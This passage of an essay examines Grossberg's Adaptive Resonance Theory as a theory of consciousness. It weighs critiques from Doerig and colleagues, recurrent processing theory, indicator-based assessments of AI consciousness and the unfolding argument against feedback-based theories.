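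This is evidence for a theory of how the brain constructs edges and surfaces. It bears on consciousness only because people report seeing the blue square. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog make the same point in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (2020) with another illusion, the grey spots that appear at the crossings of a white grid. Simple interactions between cells in the retina could produce the spots, but nobody would call an explanation of those interactions a theory of consciousness. The viewer is conscious with or without the spots, and only the content of the experience changes.

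### Agnosia and damage to the parietal cortex

Patient D.F. had visual form agnosia, an inability to recognise shapes by sight. When researchers showed her a slot and asked which way it was tilted, her answers bore little relation to the true angle, whether she gave them in words or with her hand. Yet she posted a card through the slot accurately, and her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it moved.

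Grossberg explains this with his two visual resonances. Damage to D.F.'s recognition pathway prevents a feature–category resonance, so she does not know the slot's orientation. Her surface–shroud resonance survives, so she sees the slot and can act on it.

D.F.'s case is good evidence that recognition and action use partly separate pathways, but it is awkward for Grossberg's account of consciousness. She used the slot's orientation to guide her hand, although she could not report it. If she did not consciously see the orientation, as many researchers believe, then unconscious visual information can be enough to select and guide a skilled action. If she did see it, Grossberg must explain why she could not show the angle with her hand when asked. His distinction between seeing and knowing favours the view that she saw it, but her behaviour alone cannot establish this.

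Damage to the parietal cortex can leave patients unable to sustain attention, and in the disorder called neglect they ignore one side of space. Both effects fit the idea that parietal areas maintain a shroud. In Grossberg's model, a brief parietal signal shuts off the old category when attention moves to a new object, which prevents the brain from learning the two objects as one. A brain-scanning experiment by Chiu and Yantis also fits this idea. It found a brief parietal signal both when people shifted attention in space and when they switched the rule they were using to sort things, which supports the model's account of attention and category switching. But the experiment did not measure awareness, and attention and awareness fail together in neglect, so neither the experiment nor neglect shows which of the two the shroud supports.

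### Telling conscious from unconscious processing

Doerig and colleagues argue that a theory of consciousness has to explain what they call paradigm cases, in which the brain processes a stimulus with or without awareness. In masking, for example, an arrow flashes briefly and a second shape follows. With the right timing, people do not see the arrow, but they still respond faster when the second shape points the same way. A theory must identify what differs between trials on which people see the arrow and trials on which they don't.

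Many proposed mechanisms fail this test because they also operate unconsciously. One is binding, which combines an object's separate features into a whole. Doerig and colleagues cite evidence that whole objects can influence later perception without awareness, so binding can't be what makes perception conscious. They list Grossberg among the researchers who link binding with consciousness, but direct the objection at Gerald Edelman's theory of Neural Darwinism.

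They judge ART, one of the 13 theories they assess, more favourably. Resonance may or may not follow a stimulus, so ART allows for both conscious and unconscious processing and can address masking. It also addresses which animals and machines are conscious, since any system with the right resonances would be. They add that unconscious resonances may weaken this answer, and they ask for an exact account of how conscious and unconscious resonances differ.

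Passing the test requires only that resonance could be the difference. As *Quantifying empirical support for theories of consciousness* (2024) points out, these criteria take little account of how much evidence a theory has. In his reply, Grossberg cites models that explain masking, binocular rivalry, change blindness and several other effects. It would help more to measure the proposed V4–parietal resonance while the same stimulus is sometimes seen and sometimes missed. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) shows how such a test can work. Supporters of the two rival theories, neither of which was ART, committed in advance to conflicting predictions, for example about whether activity lasts as long as the experience does.

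Unconscious learning is a harder case for ART than masking. Doerig and colleagues mention an experiment in which people learned about the features of an image that stayed suppressed from awareness throughout. In ART, the brain needs resonance to learn visual features stably. So either these people learned without resonance, which contradicts this account of learning, or they had an unconscious resonance that included visual feature detectors. Grossberg's claim permits the second possibility, but the feature-detector condition then doesn't explain why the resonance was unconscious.

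### The small-network objection

Doerig and colleagues also object that a very small network could satisfy the theory. They estimate that fewer than 100 neurons could implement even a hierarchy of adaptive resonances. If such a network is conscious, consciousness is extremely common, and a human brain may contain billions of separate conscious networks. If it isn't, consciousness must require something besides resonance, and that other factor might explain more than resonance does. They reject size alone as this factor, because millions of neurons that all do the same thing behave like a single neuron.

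Grossberg replies that calling models small or large is unhelpful. He says the important thing is that several processing stages resolve the uncertainties of the raw input in a particular order. This requirement goes beyond resonance and would rule out a simple loop of two neurons, but not a miniature network that has all the stages and handles only a few pixels. Grossberg would have to call that network conscious or name a further requirement, and his reply does neither.

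The wider debate did not resolve the objection. According to *Comparing theories of consciousness* (2021), commentators broadly agreed that the field has too many theories, but several thought the criteria favoured theories that define consciousness by what a system does. In their response, the three critics noted general agreement that a theory needs an unconscious alternative, but continuing disagreement about the other criteria.

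### The feature-detector condition and the hard problem

The feature-detector condition could help answer both objections if there were separate evidence for it. Grossberg uses it to explain why the hippocampal and prefrontal resonances are unconscious, but the studies he cites there deal with attention, action and spatial memory, and do not test whether adding sensory features would make a resonance conscious. It is also unclear how directly a cell must respond to the senses. Hippocampal place cells respond to visual landmarks, but the signal passes through many other cells first.

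People could check one consequence of the condition, that every experience has some sensory or emotional content. Philosophers disagree about this. The condition is false if, as some of them think, understanding a sentence or grasping a proof involves an experience of its own, beyond any inner speech, images or feelings that accompany it.

The philosopher David Chalmers coined the term "hard problem" for the question of why brain processes come with any experience at all. Closer To Truth's *Grossberg's Adaptive Resonance Theory* reports that Grossberg believes his work makes progress on this problem, and in 2020 Grossberg wrote that the gap between brain and experience began to close with his 1980 paper. His theory offers an answer to which representations become conscious and how that helps an animal. But a Fuzzy ART program also marks a category as good enough, by comparing two numbers,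 and we need not suppose that it feels anything. Grossberg has not explained why the brain's way of marking a surface should be different.

He might answer that the question will fade as the mechanisms become clear. Doerig and colleagues consider this possibility and compare it with the history of biology, where explaining processes such as reproduction and metabolism left no separate mystery of life. Chalmers rejects the comparison because reproduction and metabolism are things that organisms do, so explaining the mechanism explains them completely. He argues that an account of everything the brain does would still leave open why experience accompanies any of it.

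## Recurrence and resonance in assessments of AI consciousness

Recent assessments of AI consciousness often include a test for feedback inside the system. This requirement comes from recurrent processing theory (RPT), the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's account of conscious vision, and not from ART. Feedback is central to both theories, but a system can pass the usual test for RPT's kind of feedback without having anything that Grossberg would call resonance.

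### Lamme's theory and its two indicators

Lamme divides seeing into two stages. Signals first travel from early visual areas to later ones, which is enough to extract features unconsciously. If the stimulus is strong enough, the later areas then send signals back to the earlier ones. This recurrent processing groups features into objects, separates figures from their background and makes the scene conscious. Lamme holds that it can do so without attention or the prefrontal cortex.

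Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, describe two kinds of evidence for this view. Experiments with masking and magnetic pulses to the brain indicate the first sweep alone does not produce conscious vision. Studies of brain damage and brain stimulation suggest people can see consciously without further processing in the prefrontal cortex, although supporters of rival theories dispute this.

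The 19 researchers wanted a way to assess AI systems that did not rely on behaviour, because a system trained on human text can imitate a conscious person while working very differently. They derived 14 indicator properties from several theories of consciousness. These are computational features that make a system a better candidate for consciousness. The researchers adopted computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, as a working assumption. They did so for practical reasons, since it makes the inner workings of an AI system relevant to whether it is conscious. They did not draw on ART.

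A journal version followed in 2025. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) groups it with the 2023 report as work that depends on philosophical assumptions such as computational functionalism.

Two of the 2023 indicators come from Lamme:

- RPT-1: the modules that take in the system's input use algorithmic recurrence
- RPT-2: those modules build organised representations of whole scenes, with objects set apart from their background

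Algorithmic recurrence means that a system repeatedly applies the same operation to its own results. In the brain, signals return to the same physical neurons, which Butlin and colleagues call implementational recurrence. A computer can instead repeat an operation by passing results through a stack of layers with identical weights. Lamme told them his theory could be read as requiring only algorithmic recurrence. He also suggested a biological reading, on which recurrent processing matters because it recruits particular neurotransmitters and receptors that help synapses change. Butlin and colleagues set the biological reading aside because it would rule out conscious AI from the start.

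RPT-1 is easy to meet, and standard recurrent networks had done so for decades. Butlin and colleagues say that meeting it may do little on its own to make consciousness more likely, but they treat failing to meet it as more informative. To represent change, a system must keep information about the past and use it in the present, so a system without any recurrence could hardly have experiences that unfold in time as human ones do.

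RPT-2 is harder to satisfy. In 2023, image classifiers often relied on local textures and ignored how the parts of an object fitted together. Butlin and colleagues found better candidates among networks that predict the next frame of a video or break a scene into objects. In one experiment they cite, after researchers added feedback connections to an ordinary image classifier, it began to respond to the Kanizsa illusion, in which people see the edges of a shape that is not there. On Lamme's view, this still falls short of RPT-2 because the illusion requires only inference about missing features, not the organisation of a whole scene.

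### What ART adds to feedback

| | Lamme's theory | RPT-1 | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | From later visual areas to earlier ones | Any repeated operation on the system's own results | Mutual excitation between levels |
| Match with a learned expectation | Not part of the core claim | Unnecessary | Necessary |
| Sustained amplification | Not part of the core claim | Unnecessary | Necessary |
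| Link to learning | Only on the biological reading | None | Resonance allows weights to change |
| Sensory features | Visual | Recurrence must be in an input module | Necessary for a resonance to be conscious |

Even a very simple memory can pass RPT-1 without resonating in Grossberg's sense. Suppose an input module stores one number, and at each step it halves the number and adds the new input. If the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the stored number goes from 1 to 0.5 to 1.25. The module has algorithmic recurrence because it applies the same operation to its own result each time. But it has no expectation to compare with the input, and the trace of each input fades instead of growing. A resonant system does pass RPT-1, because two levels that keep exciting each other are repeatedly processing their own results.

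Meeting RPT-2 does not establish resonance either, because a system could build an organised scene without resonance. In Grossberg's model of vision, resonance comes only after earlier stages have completed the scene.

Parts of resonance appear elsewhere in the 2023 report. One indicator, PP-1, is the use of predictive coding, which compares input with a learned expectation, as ART does, but does not strengthen the match. Butlin and colleagues also discuss global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when a central workspace broadcasts it to the rest of the system. One version requires recurrent loops to sustain the broadcast information, which is close to ART's sustained activity. They doubt that sustaining information this way is essential and do not make it an indicator.

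The theories also differ in what finding recurrence or resonance in an AI system would show. Doerig and colleagues read Lamme as claiming that recurrent processing is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Grossberg claims only that resonance is necessary. If he is right, an AI system cannot be conscious without resonance, but it could have resonance and still not be conscious.

### Transformers, looped models and Fuzzy ART

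Butlin and colleagues did not look for resonance in AI systems, so the verdicts here are inferences from how each architecture works.

Most large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). During one pass, signals move up through layers with separate weights, and no layer sends signals back to an earlier one. The model then chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs the same layers again. This counts as algorithmic recurrence on a loose reading, because the model applies the same operation to a text that includes its own output. It does not count on a stricter reading, because the loop runs through the finished output, while Lamme's feedback changes a percept as it forms. Hoel (2025) takes a view close to the stricter one in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, treating the growing text as an external memory that users or software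 feed back into an unchanging system.

A transformer is further from ART. As it processes a prompt, it computes how likely each possible next token is, which is a kind of learned expectation, but nothing in the architecture compares that expectation with the token that comes next. When the model generates text, it draws the next token from the expectation itself, so there is no independent input to match. Training does compare predictions with input, but worse predictions tend to change the weights more, whereas in ART a bad match stops the category from learning. A trained transformer might still have learned to make such comparisons internally, and only inspecting its internal activity could show this.

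In a looped transformer, a design that several groups used for language models in 2025, the same block of layers runs several times before the model produces a token. This is clearly algorithmic recurrence, although whether the block is an "input module" is debatable. It also comes closer to resonance, because the activity may settle into a stable pattern as the loop repeats. Researchers could test for resonance by recording the activity on each pass, but they would have to show that a learned expectation strengthens the features it shares with the input and suppresses the rest. Stable activity alone would not be enough, since a loop can also settle because every signal fades.

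State-space models also have algorithmic recurrence. They process a sequence by updating a stored state, like the one-number memory above but with many numbers. In common versions, the model multiplies each stored number by a factor below 1 at every step, so old information fades unless new input renews it. The basic update contains no template or matching test.

A Fuzzy ART program has templates and a matching test but no sustained activity. Programmers use "resonance" to mean a passed vigilance test, but no two parts of the program excite each other. The case that the program meets even RPT-1 is weak, because it updates each template from its earlier value only from one input to the next, and recognising a single familiar input involves no loop. A simulation of the full ART 1 network, with continuously changing activity, does include mutual excitation. A computational functionalist could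 count that as resonance, although the simulation would still lack the sensory and emotional features that Grossberg requires for consciousness.

### Recurrence in the 2026 frameworks

Newer assessments use probabilities instead of a checklist. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 "stances" on consciousness, from scientific theories to the informal view that a system is conscious if it seems like a person. Each stance gives its own weights to 20 general features of a system, including recurrent processing. Experts estimate how likely the system is to have each of 206 more specific properties, and these estimates raise or lower the probability that it has the general features and that it is conscious.

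Recurrence is therefore one piece of evidence, and its weight depends on the stance. This suits recurrent processing theories, which Shiller and colleagues say have not yet worked out necessary and sufficient conditions. They also say that every stance can be satisfied in fairly trivial ways, and the one-number memory is an example. Overall, they found the evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively. The evidence against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was much stronger.

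Chandaria and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind or at universities, ask which level of description of a system consciousness depends on. The five levels they consider are the system's behaviour, computations, internal causal structure, organisation as a living thing, and relationship with its environment. Their survey of theories covers recurrent processing theory but has no section on ART.

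Algorithmic recurrence appears to belong to the level of computation, and implementational recurrence to the level of causal structure. The choice of level can therefore matter more than any detail of the system. Suppose an assessor gives a looped model a 60% chance of being conscious if consciousness depends on computation and 2% if it depends on causal structure. Being 90% confident in the computational level gives an overall probability of about 54%, while being 90% confident in the causal level gives about 8%. Chandaria and colleagues report an even wider spread for current language models, from below 1% to roughly 80% under different assumptions. They say this range shows how sensitive the result is to those assumptions and should not be read as an estimate of the true probability.

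### The unfolding argument

The assessments assume that recurrence could matter to consciousness. In 2019, Doerig, Schurger, Hess and Herzog argued in *The unfolding argument* that no experiment could show that it does.

Their argument starts from the mathematical fact that any recurrent network that runs for a limited time can be replaced by a feedforward one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. In a feedforward network, signals never return to an earlier layer. To replace the one-number memory, for example, a feedforward network can take all three inputs at once, multiply them by 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and add the results, rather than updating a stored number three times. For the inputs 1, 0 and 1, this also gives 1.25. Engineers use the same kind of equivalence to train state-space models on whole sequences at once.

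Suppose a person reports what they see in a masking experiment. A feedforward copy of the relevant brain circuits would produce the same reports and button presses, but according to RPT only the person is conscious. Doerig and colleagues imagine replacing part of a patient's visual cortex with a feedforward implant that has the same inputs and outputs. The patient would notice no change they could report. The critics conclude that experiments on consciousness cannot support a theory that makes the wiring essential.

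Recordings from inside a system can reveal whether it is recurrent. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small recurrent network with a feedforward chain whose outputs were identical at the moment of response. No number of tests on inputs and outputs could tell them apart, but recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right answer after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave the same odds after about four trials. An auditor with access to an AI system's internals could therefore check for recurrence. The recordings would not show whether recurrence makes the system conscious, which is the point in dispute.

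Other critics of the argument stress practical limits. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that unfolding a brain-sized network over even a few hundred milliseconds might take more than astronomical resources, but that depends on the method. Copying the network once for each millisecond would need 500 copies for half a second, which is impractical but far from astronomical. Using a single layer or a lookup table could require vastly more resources. The paper's better point is that damage may make the looped and unfolded networks behave differently, because destroying a unit in a loop removes it from every later step, while destroying one in an unfolded copy removes it from only one step.

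### Can ART circuits be unfolded?

Doerig and colleagues class ART as a computational theory, a type they think usually withstands the unfolding argument. Under a computational theory, any system that performs the right function could count as conscious, whatever its wiring. A feedforward copy of a recurrent network would then count as conscious too, and experiments could test every claim the theory makes.

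In his 2020 reply, Grossberg says that ART's feedback circuits "cannot be unfolded into a feedforward network" because they combine learning, expectation, attention, resonance and synchrony. He adds that ART follows uniquely from a thought experiment about how a brain can correct a coding error when no single cell can detect that an error has occurred. He gives no proof in the reply and only cites his 2019 paper.

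While its weights are fixed, an ART circuit can be unfolded like any other recurrent circuit. A computer simulates a resonance by calculating every unit's activity at one moment from the activity a moment before. An engineer could give each moment its own layer and reproduce half a second of resonance, in one-millisecond steps, with 500 layers. The thought experiment does not change this, because even if ART were the only design that solved the problem, the copy would use the same design with its steps carried out in successive layers.

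Learning makes Grossberg's claim more plausible. In the reordered ART 1 example, the network created a category for 1110000011 but later rejected the same input from that category, because another input had trimmed the template in between. A static network that receives only the current ten digits must give the same answer both times, so it cannot replace the ART network.

A feedforward network can reproduce the behavior of a circuit that learns if it also receives the earlier inputs. For three presentations of ten binary digits each, a lookup table would need about a billion rows, and each further presentation would multiply that number by 1,024. Unfolding requires much less, only one copy of the circuit for each presentation, with each copy passing its templates to the next as signals. So learning does not prevent unfolding over a fixed number of inputs.

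O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger, who also co-wrote the original argument, proved a related limit in *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument*. According to Closer to Truth, they showed that no static feedforward network can match a recurrent network that keeps changing its own weights over unlimited time. Grossberg is right about that case, but a person receives only a limited amount of input in a lifetime.

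Hoel argues that a static system given every earlier input along with the current one is not a fair substitute for a learning system, because it receives a different kind of input and something must store the history for it. A fair substitute would also have to learn. This restriction is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the substitute must resonate, because engineers already have one that learns without mutual excitation. The ordinary ART 1 program keeps its own templates and updates them as each input arrives. With fast learning, it is meant to sort inputs into the same categories as the full network.

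Hoel proposes continual learning as one way for a theory to escape the unfolding argument, provided the learning is present in every conscious moment. ART links consciousness to learning more closely than most theories do, but it does not fully meet this condition. Its stability proof guarantees that templates eventually stop changing when the inputs are binary, and a familiar input can then produce resonance without any learning. A static copy would respond in the same way at such a moment. Grossberg could meet Hoel's condition only by claiming that every conscious resonance changes some weight in the brain, which ART does not require.

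### Same behaviour, different algorithm

Another reply to the unfolding argument accepts that the feedforward copy is possible but denies that it must have the same experiences. At a seminar hosted by the Asia Pacific Consciousness Network, one speaker compared the copy to Blockhead, an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Few people think Blockhead understands anything, however good its answers are. If two systems can produce the same answers while only one of them thinks, perhaps only one is conscious.

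Computational functionalists can accept this reply because they care about how a system computes its answers as well as what the answers are. *When philosophical nuance matters* similarly says that RPT may be compatible with functionalism if "function" includes the abstract structure of a network.

How much the reply helps depends on the kind of copy. A stack of layers with shared weights performs the same steps as the loop it replaces. Butlin and colleagues count it as algorithmically recurrent, so it passes their indicator RPT-1, as the loop does. A lookup table fails because it reaches the same answers without those steps. In an unfolded copy of an ART circuit, matched activity would grow from layer to layer, but no unit would stay active or receive its own signal back. Whether that counts as resonance depends on whether Grossberg means a pattern of computation or a physical process. His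 insistence that the circuits cannot be unfolded suggests he means a physical process.

Hoel answers that different algorithms raise the same problem as different wiring. Every computable function has a shortest program that computes it. If a theory implies different conclusions about whether that program and a longer equivalent are conscious, it conflicts with the behavioural evidence, which is the same for both. If its conclusions are always the same for both, they depend only on behaviour and cannot be tested against it.

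The first half of this dilemma works only if a substitute's reports are as trustworthy as a person's. Butlin and colleagues reject that assumption for AI systems, and a defender of RPT or ART could reject it for the feedforward copy. The copy's claim to see an arrow would then be no evidence against a theory that calls it unconscious, but the copy would provide no evidence for that theory either. Masking and brain stimulation can show that human vision depends on feedback, but not whether a system that produces the same reports without feedback has experiences.
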